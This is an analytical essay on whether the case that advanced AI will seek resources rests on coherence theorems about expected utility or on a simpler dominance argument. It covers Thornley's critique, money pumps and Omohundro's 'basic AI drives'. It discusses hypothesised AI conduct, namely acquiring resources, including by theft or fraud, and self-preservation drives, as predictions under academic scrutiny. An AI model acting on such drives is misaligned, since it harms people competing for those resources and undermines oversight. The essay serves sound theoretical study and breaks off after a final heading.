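# Do Arguments for AI Risk Need Coherence Theorems, or Is Dominance Enough to Predict Resource Acquisition?

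## What are coherence theorems, and where do they enter the case for AI risk?

Coherence theorems are mathematical results that connect avoiding self-defeating behaviour with having orderly beliefs or preferences. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually use the term more narrowly, for theorems that an agent is liable to make choices that are worse by its own standards unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of how much it values the possible outcomes. Since about 2007, researchers worried about AI have used such theorems to predict what very capable systems would do. The most important prediction for catastrophic risk is that, almost regardless of what they were designed to do, these systems would gather resources such as money, energy, computing power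 and raw matter, and would compete with people for them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem of the narrow kind exists. If he is right, the prediction that AI agents will acquire resources has lost one of its oldest supports. A dominance argument may still support it. If more resources are at least as good for an agent by every standard it has, and better by at least one, then the agent has a reason to want them even if its standards don't combine into a single utility function. Both arguments use terms from decision theory.

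### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. In an example from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.2 probability of staying dry and a 0.8 probability of getting wet. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

One way to rank lotteries is to weigh each outcome by its probability. A bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. But agents may care about more than money, so in expected utility theory a utility takes the place of each sum: a number for how desirable the agent finds the outcome. The agent's own degrees of belief take the place of objective chances, which it seldom knows. For an act a, let Cr(s) be the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state s,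 and let U(a, s) be the utility of doing a in that state. Then

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the act with the highest total.

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this pattern, for some utility function, if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. As Thornley states them, the axioms are:

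1. Completeness. For all lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X (or both, in which case it is indifferent).
2. Transitivity. If the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it prefers X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z.
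4. Continuity. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there is some p short of 1 at which it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to Y, and some q above 0 at which it strictly prefers Y to qX + (1−q)Z.

Transitive preferences work like heights. A woman who is taller than her brother is also taller than anyone shorter than he is. Independence means that somebody who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip for "tea on heads, nothing on tails" to one for "coffee on heads, nothing on tails", because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads. Continuity means that an agent with a middling option will gamble it for a good enough chance of something better, but will keep it if the chance of something worse is too high.

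An agent is "representable as maximising expected utility" if there is some utility function on which its choices have the highest expected utility. The agent doesn't have to contain that function. Bales distinguishes the claim that an AI system will calculate expected utilities from the claim that it will act as if it did, and he works with the second because the difference doesn't matter for prediction. None of the theorem's four axioms concerns wasted money or clever opponents, so an argument from "this agent never wastes anything" to "this agent maximises expected utility" needs a separate premise connecting the two.

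### Preferential gaps and dominated options

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having to choose one doesn't guarantee this, because, as Thornley shows, an agent can lack a strict preference in two different ways. If it is indifferent, a small bribe to take one option will make it prefer that option, but if its preferences are incomplete, it may still prefer neither.

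An agent that cares about money has no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If the first pot gains a dollar, the agent strictly prefers it. The agent was indifferent between the original pots, meaning that any improvement to one, however slight, would make the agent strictly prefer it. The agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg with an added dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. If so, it was never indifferent between the egg and the album, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences, which violates Completeness.

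Forcing the agent to choose does not remove its preferential gap. It can pick the album on a whim or toss a coin, and it can toss the coin again when offered the dollar.

The second idea is the dominated option. An option is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The same definition applies to whole strategies. The best-known way to fall into a dominated strategy is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead.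 He then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway, and one penny less.

In a second example from the same essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has as many oranges as before and three fewer apples, so even someone who refuses to compare apples with oranges can tell that she has done badly, without knowing how many apples an orange is worth.

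### Two agents that do not maximise expected utility

Two simple agents serve as test cases for both arguments. Each has several utility functions instead of one, and each violates a different axiom.

The first is the unanimity agent. It prefers one option to another only if every one of its utility functions ranks the option at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Suppose it has two functions, one for market value and one for sentiment, and that the egg scores (10, 2) and the album (3, 9). Neither option scores higher on both functions, so the agent has no preference between them. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its score to, say, (10.1, 2). The agent prefers this to the plain egg but still has no preference between it and the album, which is a preferential gap. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without Completeness in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok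 proved that preferences satisfying Transitivity, Independence and a suitable continuity condition, but not necessarily Completeness, are those that can be represented by unanimous agreement among a set of utility functions.

The "suitable continuity condition" can't be Continuity as stated above, because the unanimity agent violates it. The agent prefers (2, 1) to (2, 0), and (2, 0) to (0, 0). But any gamble that gives (2, 1) with probability less than 1, and (0, 0) otherwise, scores less than 2 on the first function, so the agent never prefers the gamble to (2, 0). This is a technicality that arises only in edge cases, and the argument below relies instead on the agent's failure to satisfy Completeness.

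The second is the bargaining agent, which treats its utility functions as parties to a negotiation and settles their conflicts by a rule. A standard rule, from John Nash's bargaining theory, is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over a fallback. Let the fallback be (0, 0), and consider only options that leave neither party below it. Option J gives (1, 0) and option K gives (0, 1), so the product of gains is 0 for each. A fair coin flip between them, M, gives each party an expected gain of 0.5, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the agent strictly prefers the coin flip to either of its possible outcomes. No expected-utility maximiser does that, because the expected utility of a coin flip is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes and cannot exceed that of the better one.

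The agent's preferences violate Independence. The agent strictly prefers M to J, so by Independence it should also prefer "half M, half K" to "half J, half K". The first of these gives J with probability 0.25 and K with probability 0.75, for a product of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The second is the original coin flip and scores 0.25, so the agent prefers it instead.

The bargaining agent has complete and transitive preferences because it scores every such option with a single number. It also satisfies Continuity and violates only Independence. It needs a tie-break rule, however, because the product rule alone scores both (1, 0) and (2, 0) as 0, so the agent might choose (1, 0) even though (2, 0) dominates it. Having the agent prefer the larger gain when products tie fixes this.

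### How coherence came into arguments about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to apply this material to advanced AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to modify themselves would converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's economics and would exhibit four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), extends the claim to sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

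Omohundro's reasoning has two stages. In the first, he takes the expected utility theorem to show that an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example is a traveller with circular preferences among three cities, who drives round and round burning fuel. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) explains why an AI system would remove such irrationalities from itself when people have not. He argues that evolution and markets remove only those that competitors currently exploit, whereas a machine inspecting its own design would consider every weakness it might have and remove each one unless the drawbacks of doing so were too great.

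Omohundro makes one remark about completeness, in another talk that he posted in November 2007 together with *The Basic AI Drives*. He grants that the theorem requires all outcomes to be comparable, and defends this requirement by saying that a system may face a choice between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" The system will choose, but it may still have preferential gaps, as the egg and the album show.

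In the second stage, from the same talk, Omohundro reasons that having more resources will help a system meet almost any set of goals more effectively, so systems will be driven to acquire them, by theft or fraud if nobody has built in a respect for property. His example is a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. He allows that reliable punishment could keep even an agent without a conscience in line. This stage uses strikingly little of the first. Omohundro makes the claim about almost any set of goals without mentioning an axiom, and someone who had never heard of expected utility could understand it.

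Yudkowsky gave the first stage its most influential form, and the phrase "coherence theorems" its currency. He starts from a plain standard, that an agent should not throw away things it wants, and tries to recover the mathematics from that. One of his cases is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about the number of lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have moved the money, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. Once no such rearrangement remains, Robert's choices fit a single price: he will have taken, for instance, every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refused every option that costs more. Robert may never have thought of a figure, and may find the very idea repugnant.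 (Options too large for his remaining budget spoil the neatness, as Yudkowsky notes.)

From cases like this Yudkowsky generalises to a large family of theorems, all pointing towards probabilities and expected utility. He uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some given way if it is to avoid some given kind of self-defeating behaviour. Many theorems fit that description. Thornley denies only that there are coherence theorems in a narrower sense, meaning results that would establish expected utility maximisation in full. Below, "coherence theorem" has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted. Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a mind much more capable than ours would still look coherent to us, because we could not spot its remaining mistakes.

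In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes up Omohundro's second stage, largely sets aside the first, and defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things raise an agent's chance of achieving almost any final goal in most circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are one example, because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use, including faster computation, back-up systems and defences. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

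Bostrom hedges the thesis more than its later reputation suggests. Agents that can't easily acquire resources may not find expansion worthwhile, and rivals of similar power complicate matters in ways he says we do not fully understand. He is also unconvinced that the risk of exploitation gives agents much reason to be coherent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Dutch books give an agent no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, because an agent that expects to meet no cunning bookmakers, or declines to bet, loses little by leaving some in. In his discussion of resources, expected utility appears only in the footnote about paperclips. One of the founding statements of the case that AI systems would seek resources therefore hardly relies on coherence.

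### The two arguments, premise by premise

Put together, the stages make what one may call the coherence argument:

1. Unless an agent is representable as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility will, on nearly any utility function, seek resources.
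5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will seek resources.

Steps 1 to 3 closely follow Thornley's version. Bales sets out a similar argument in which each of the four axioms needs its own money pump to support it. He adds the condition that knowing a system maximises expected utility must help us predict what it will do.

That condition bears directly on step 4. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So the fact that a system maximises expected utility cannot by itself imply that it gathers resources. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logical point but replies that probability is what matters. A system whose actual internal preferences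 conflict has an incentive to repair them, and the repaired version will probably resemble the original. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. Grace offers this as a guess and says that the strength of the force is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Grace's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes step 4 a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and no theorem about the form of preferences can establish that.

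The other argument is shorter:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid dominated options.
2. Having fewer resources is dominated by having more: more is at least as good by every standard the system has, and better by at least one.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will seek resources, whether or not they maximise expected utility.

"Dominance argument" is a convenient label for this; nobody appears to have published the argument under that name. The closest published version is in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which treats power as having a larger set of options to choose from. It differs in assuming that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this assumption substantive and says in a footnote that he is sceptical of the coherence arguments that would justify it.

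Both arguments assume that advanced systems avoid dominated options, and for much the same reasons. Bales points to the work developers will put into making their systems competent. Grace lists three sources of pressure: the system's own incentive to reform, the incentives of whoever builds or selects it, and the advantage coherent agents have over incoherent competitors. But the coherence argument needs a stronger version of the assumption. It must hold for whole strategies across every possible series of trades, because a single inconsistency, even one nobody exploits, prevents the system from being represented as an expected utility maximizer. The dominance argument assumes only that a system won't settle for less of something useful when it could have more with no downside.

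The coherence argument uses a theorem about the form of an agent's preferences and then, at step 4, adds a claim about their content. The dominance argument doesn't use the theorem, but its claim about content must hold for every standard the agent has. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, one for chess games won and one for land left wild, and acquiring a data centre would move it from (10, 8) to (15, 7). If the agent maximises the sum of the two, its total rises from 18 to 22, so it acquires the data centre. If it is a unanimity agent, the one-point loss on wild land leaves it with no preference either way, and the dominance argument doesn't predict what it will do.

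## Does any theorem show that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility?

The coherence argument starts from the claim that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the results that writers on AI have cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. He appears to be right about each one. The result that comes closest assumes Completeness, which is the axiom most open to doubt.

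### What the cited theorems prove

Leonard Savage proved a theorem of the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but he derived the agent's degrees of belief from its preferences instead of taking the probabilities as given, as they did. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey proved a third theorem of this kind. All three are representation theorems, and none of them involves losses.

Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It has then spent £1.20 and will get back exactly £1. Bets that guarantee a loss in this way exist if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A companion result shows that agents are also open to a guaranteed loss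 if they revise their beliefs on new evidence by anything other than the standard rule, conditionalisation. An agent whose beliefs meet both requirements may still have a preferential gap between an egg and an album. Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities, doesn't constrain preferences either.

That leaves the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to the theorem, a policy for acting on one's observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice has a utility of 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, millet has 0 and 10, and barley has 4 in both. Neither rice nor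 millet dominates barley, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected utility is 5 in either kind of year. Barley also fails to maximise expected utility whatever the probability p of a wet year, because rice scores 10p, millet scores 10(1 − p), and the larger of these is always at least 5. If barley gave 7 instead of 4, nothing would dominate it, and it would maximise expected utility for a farmer who thought both kinds of year equally likely.

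This is almost the premise that the coherence argument needs. But the example gave each harvest a single utility, which assumes that the farmer can compare them all. In an exchange with a critic, Thornley explained where the proof fails without this assumption, known as Completeness. Without it, there is no single utility function, so a policy does not correspond to a list of numbers, one for each circumstance. Without those lists, one cannot draw the line (or, with more circumstances, the hyperplane) that separates the agent's policy from the policies that would dominate it, and the probabilities come from the slope of that line. If the farmer scores each harvest once for income and once for soil health, and has no rate of exchange between the two, the proof as it stands does not apply.

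Omohundro (2007) tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, without axioms. Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. Omohundro ignores Continuity, and for choices under uncertainty he relies on a simplified version of an argument by Jerry Green, who had assumed every axiom except Independence. Omohundro also ignores Completeness, and so treats a lack of cycles as equivalent to transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, makes a similar complaint about the classic money pump, which works only against cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates Transitivity without having cyclic preferences.

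A reader answered Thornley with a short theorem about what follows from the absence of money pumps. It concerns an agent that puts a price on moving between any two of a finite number of possible worlds. Suppose no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the three moves would make a round trip at a loss. Thornley accepts the theorem but observes that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of establishing expected utility maximisation. The theorem also assumes Completeness, as the reader acknowledged, since the agent has a price for every move.

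### The money pump for Completeness

Even if no theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility, money-pump arguments might. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses them to defend Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity as requirements of rationality. He claims that the money pumps for the first three axioms are compelling and that the case for Continuity is weaker. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they depend on his argument for Completeness.

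Its simplest form comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Take the unanimity agent again. It holds the Fabergé egg and a dollar (A), which it strictly prefers to the egg alone (A−), and it has a preferential gap between the wedding album (B) and each of them. It knows that two offers are coming:

1. It can swap A for B. It prefers neither, so it may accept.
2. If it has accepted, it can then swap B for A−. Again it prefers neither, so it may accept.

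An agent that accepts both offers ends up with the egg but not the dollar, when it could have kept both by doing nothing. It has chosen a dominated strategy while knowing all the trades.

But the agent's preferences did not require it to accept. Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has turned down. The agent turned down A when it took the album, so it will not take A−, which it likes less than A. Keeping the album does not go against its preferences, since it did not prefer A− to the album.

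The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if the agent also strictly prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent then strictly prefers X to Z. Both remaining options are therefore worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

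A similar rule would help an agent with cyclic preferences less. It could refuse to complete the cycle, but wherever it stopped, it would still prefer another of the options. Foresight doesn't reliably protect it either. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) discuss pumps that exploit cyclic agents even when those agents reason backwards. They also warn that backward reasoning, as usually understood, implausibly requires the agent to keep trusting its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Thornley's third assumption may face some of the same difficulty when the series of trades is long.

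Thornley's second assumption, that the agent knows the trades in advance, seems the most doubtful for a machine acting in the world. He answers that complete preferences would not protect an uninformed agent either. Such an agent might pass up A expecting something better, then find only A− and something worse on offer. It would end up with less than it could have had because its beliefs were mistaken. This is a fair reply, but in a later comment he grants that foreknowledge may be a poor assumption for predicting what advanced AI systems will do, and that without it there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

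The rule as first stated also gives the wrong result in some cases involving chance. Suppose an agent turns down £5 for a coin toss between £20 and £1, and gets £1. Someone then offers it £4 in exchange for the £1. The agent strictly prefers the £5 it refused to £4, so the rule forbids the trade, which is absurd. Thornley therefore amended the rule to apply only where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. The amended rule allows the agent to take the £4. It ends up with less than the £5 it refused only because it lost the coin toss.

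A different problem arises when trades would improve on what the agent already has. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed that agents with incomplete preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley objects that such an agent will miss free gains. If it holds the egg, and can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, it will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. Thornley's own rule, read literally, also permits the agent to keep the egg, because in doing so it has not chosen anything worse than an option it had already turned down. To avoid missing such gains, the agent must compare whole plans at the start and discard any plan whose result it likes strictly less than another plan's. Sami Petersen has since worked out a choice rule along these lines. Thornley's rule therefore seems repairable, but his claim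 that it makes agents "immune to all possible money-pumps" is too strong for the rule as he words it.

### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson has a second pump, which is meant to ensure that the agent cannot avoid a loss. It relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, and not on those it has passed up. By this principle, swapping the album (B) for the plain egg (A−) cannot be irrational, because only those two options remain and the agent prefers neither. Yet making both swaps is irrational, because it loses a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson adds that any irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must have been the first swap. A rational agent that can have A must therefore take it whenever the alternative is to go on to a choice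 between A− and B. He uses this requirement to construct a longer series of choices in which an agent with a preferential gap must act at every step in a way that leads to a loss.

Gustafsson's duty of precaution is hard to accept if we take preferential gaps seriously. Suppose an agent has no preference between apples and bananas. It can take a banana now, or go on to choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The duty requires it to take the banana now, in case it later picks the worse one. But the agent can go on and take the apple, as one of Thornley's readers pointed out, and it will have nothing to regret.

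Thornley answers that Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents must have complete preferences, while the coherence argument needs advanced AI systems to have them in fact. The coherence argument therefore has to use Separability as a prediction that an advanced system's choices will not depend on options it can no longer reach. Any system that follows Thornley's rule falsifies that prediction, and agents with incomplete preferences have good reason to follow it. Another post makes this point in its title, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. *On Money-Pump Arguments* adds that updateless agents, which carry out the policy they would have chosen at the outset instead of deciding afresh at each step, also reject Separability. In his book, Gustafsson argues against sticking to plans in this way, and he may be right about what rationality requires. But Separability itself gives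 no reason to predict that a capable machine would ignore its record of what it has refused.

### Narrow definitions and rare violations

Several readers thought Thornley's conclusion followed only from how he defined "coherence theorem". One compared him to someone who says there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem might not hold. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem links some kind of consistency to avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour.

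Thornley replies that the coherence argument fails however we specify the behaviour and the consistency. If the behaviour is "paying to go round in circles" and the consistency is "having no cyclic preferences", the theorem is true but doesn't show that agents must maximise expected utility. If they are "choosing dominated strategies" and "maximising expected utility", the claim would be strong enough for the argument, but it is false. The critics have a point about the title, since most people would count von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a coherence theorem. But none of them produced a theorem that supports the argument's first premise.

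A more substantial reply is that small departures from expected utility don't matter. People worried about AI can accept that a very powerful system might fail to maximise expected utility in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley says that this doesn't address his claim, which is that some agents do not maximise expected utility and yet would not choose a dominated strategy in any situation, however contrived. The gaps also need not be few. The unanimity agent has a gap wherever its utility functions disagree, which could be most of the time if the functions are very different. If AI systems have only a handful of gaps, the coherence argument may still hold approximately. That they have so few would have to be shown separately, because the theorems don't bear on how many gaps AI systems have.

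One critic kept asking for an example of something powerful that was incoherent and yet not dominated. Otherwise, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which loses nothing by its own standards because it has none. Thornley replied that a rock wouldn't serve as his example, because one can represent it as indifferent between everything and so as having complete preferences. The unanimity agent is a better example. It tosses a coin between the album and the egg, even when a dollar is added to the egg, but it always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. No utility function over these options fits that pattern. Yet if the agent also plans ahead and remembers what it has refused, no series of trades among them can lead it into a dominated strategy. This example doesn't settle whether an advanced system would keep choosing by coin toss.

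### A coherence theorem without money pumps

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, try to do without trades and adversaries. Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. The agent observes the whole state, and its action may depend only on that state and the time. Only the state at the final time has value.

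In such a world, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal. The simplest example is the policy of always staying put when every state can be reached from every other. An agent that starts in Paris stays there when it could have gone to Rome, so if this policy is optimal, Paris must be at least as good as Rome. The agent would also stay in Rome if it started there, so Rome must be at least as good as Paris. The same holds for every other pair of places, so they must all be equally good.

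The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum runs over the states S′ that the agent can reach next. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest V. Suppose that it moves to A from one state and to B from another, when both moves were available each time. If the policy is optimal, the first choice means that V(A) is at least V(B), and the second that V(B) is at least V(A), so they are equal. The final state that the policy reaches from A must then be exactly as valuable as the one it reaches from B. When a chain of such equalities links all the final states, no unequal values will fit. When it does not, the final states fall into groups, and the policy's choices between the groups contain no cycles. One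 can therefore rank the groups in a way that makes the policy optimal.

This is a real theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to extend to policies that are only approximately optimal, where an inconsistency would imply that two values differ by at most a small amount. But it supports the coherence argument less than it appears to. It contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent weights utilities by them. Wentworth and Lorell call this the main sense in which the theorem is a toy, and say that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The theorem also assumes complete preferences over final states, because it assigns each one a number. When a reader objected that this assumed most of what a coherence theorem ought to derive, Wentworth replied that he starts from the idea of optimising some distant part of the world, which he takes to mean maximising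 a utility function over it. Supporters of incomplete preferences will want an argument for equating the two.

The agent's choice can depend only on the current state and the time, so it cannot follow Thornley's rule unless the state includes a record of what it has refused. Another reader worked through what happens if it does. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A when it enters a building by the front door and to prize room B when it enters by the side door. If the rooms are the final states, its choices are inconsistent. If the state also records which door it used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different states, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and the inconsistency disappears. The inconsistency returns if we insist that the agent doesn't care about the record. But Thornley's agent doesn't value the record either, and uses it only to decide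 between options it has no preference between. Calling this inconsistent assumes that a single ranking determines its choices.

### Does every agent maximise some utility function?

Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and Grace notes that Richard Ngo agrees. This objection also relies on utility functions over complete histories of the world. For any agent, there is such a function that assigns higher utility to histories in which the agent behaves as it is disposed to behave.

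Thornley says that some agents cannot be represented as expected-utility maximisers and Shah says that all agents can, but they are talking about utility functions over different things. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are over flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if they are over sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. We can't predict anything from a coherence argument until we specify what the preferences are about. If they are about ordinary outcomes, the first premise of the argument is false, because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. If they are about whole histories, the first premise is trivially true, because every agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and the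 later step to seeking resources fails for the reason Shah gave.

Wentworth and Lorell think that people who raise the triviality objection usually don't understand what coherence is about, though they say Shah knew the point was misleading in isolation. They agree that anything maximises some function if one can attach rewards to every moment. Their theorem has content because it assumes an agent that gets no rewards along the way and cares about something far off in time. They argue that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to look like a utility maximiser in this more demanding sense.

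Restricting utility to final states does not quite remove the problem. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out that if the agent always starts from the same state and paths never rejoin after splitting, only one path leads to each final state, so one can explain any path as the best way to reach where it ends. In principle physics works this way, so a preference for never using one's little finger is equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about the positions of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, the real world offers many routes to the same result. Wentworth called the point technically correct and said that handling it properly would require adding uncertainty to the model.

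These answers show that coherence can have content if we add an assumption about what the agent wants. Shah makes a similar point. He accepts that coherence theorems can yield real predictions about a particular system once someone has specified what counts as a limited resource for it, but he objects to arguing from intelligence alone to danger. Byrnes would rather start from the claim that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, and then discuss whether people are likely to build them. That seems more useful than debating axioms.

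### What money pumps take for granted

Money pumps need an assumption of this kind too. Omohundro describes vulnerabilities as things that cause a system to "lose resources without benefit". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of a traveller with circular preferences among three cities, who is going to "waste a lot of money on taxi rides". This is a loss only if the traveller would rather have the money. A traveller who enjoys taxi rides, or has no use for money, can keep circling without doing badly by their own standards.

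Wentworth makes the assumption explicit. He argues that coherence theorems of the money-pump kind need a resource that works like money, which he calls a measuring stick of utility. More of it must be better, other things equal, and amounts of it must add up. An agent then counts as preferring mushroom pizza to pepperoni if it will spend some of the resource to swap pepperoni for mushroom. If it spends $3 going from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back to anchovy, either it has no utility function over toppings alone or it does not always prefer more money to less, and we cannot tell which from the pump alone. Wentworth defends the assumption by appeal to instrumental convergence, but admits that this defence is intuitive and that he has no general method for identifying what counts as a resource in an unfamiliar world.

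The assumption need not concern money. In the pump for Completeness, A− could be the same egg with a scratch on it, so long as the agent minds the scratch. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, values over final states take the place of a resource. But the versions of the coherence argument that Omohundro and others used to argue that AI systems will seek resources do involve an agent that minds losing them. A modest version of the conclusion is therefore assumed before any theorem is applied. Anyone who grants that an AI system prefers more money to less, other things equal, has granted the second premise of the dominance argument for that one resource. This doesn't make the coherence argument circular, because an agent can object to losing a cent for nothing without wanting to acquire a power station.

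## Would an agent with incomplete preferences come to act like an expected-utility maximiser?

If Thornley is right, an agent can have preferential gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, but it may still have a reason to remove the gaps. An agent with several utility functions might do better on all of them by trading them off at a fixed rate. It would then become an expected-utility maximiser without anyone having to money-pump it. Wentworth has argued both sides of this question.

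### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. It has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, and keeps whichever it has. The agent behaves like a committee of two in which either member can veto a swap that lowers its own score. One member counts only pepperoni and the other only mushroom, so plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both together (1, 1). This is the unanimity agent with an added rule that it keeps what it has, instead of tossing a coin, when it has no preference.

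A committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is the fewest axes needed to plot the options so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every axis. Preferences that a single utility function can represent need only one axis.

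Wentworth thought committees were a better model of many real systems than single maximisers. His main example was a financial market. Nobody can reliably pump money out of an efficient market, but the trades it accepts depend on who holds the wealth, and traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth. So a market may respond differently to the same offer at the same prices, depending on its history. On this view, a system that nobody can exploit might be a committee rather than a single maximiser.

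### What the members gain from a contract

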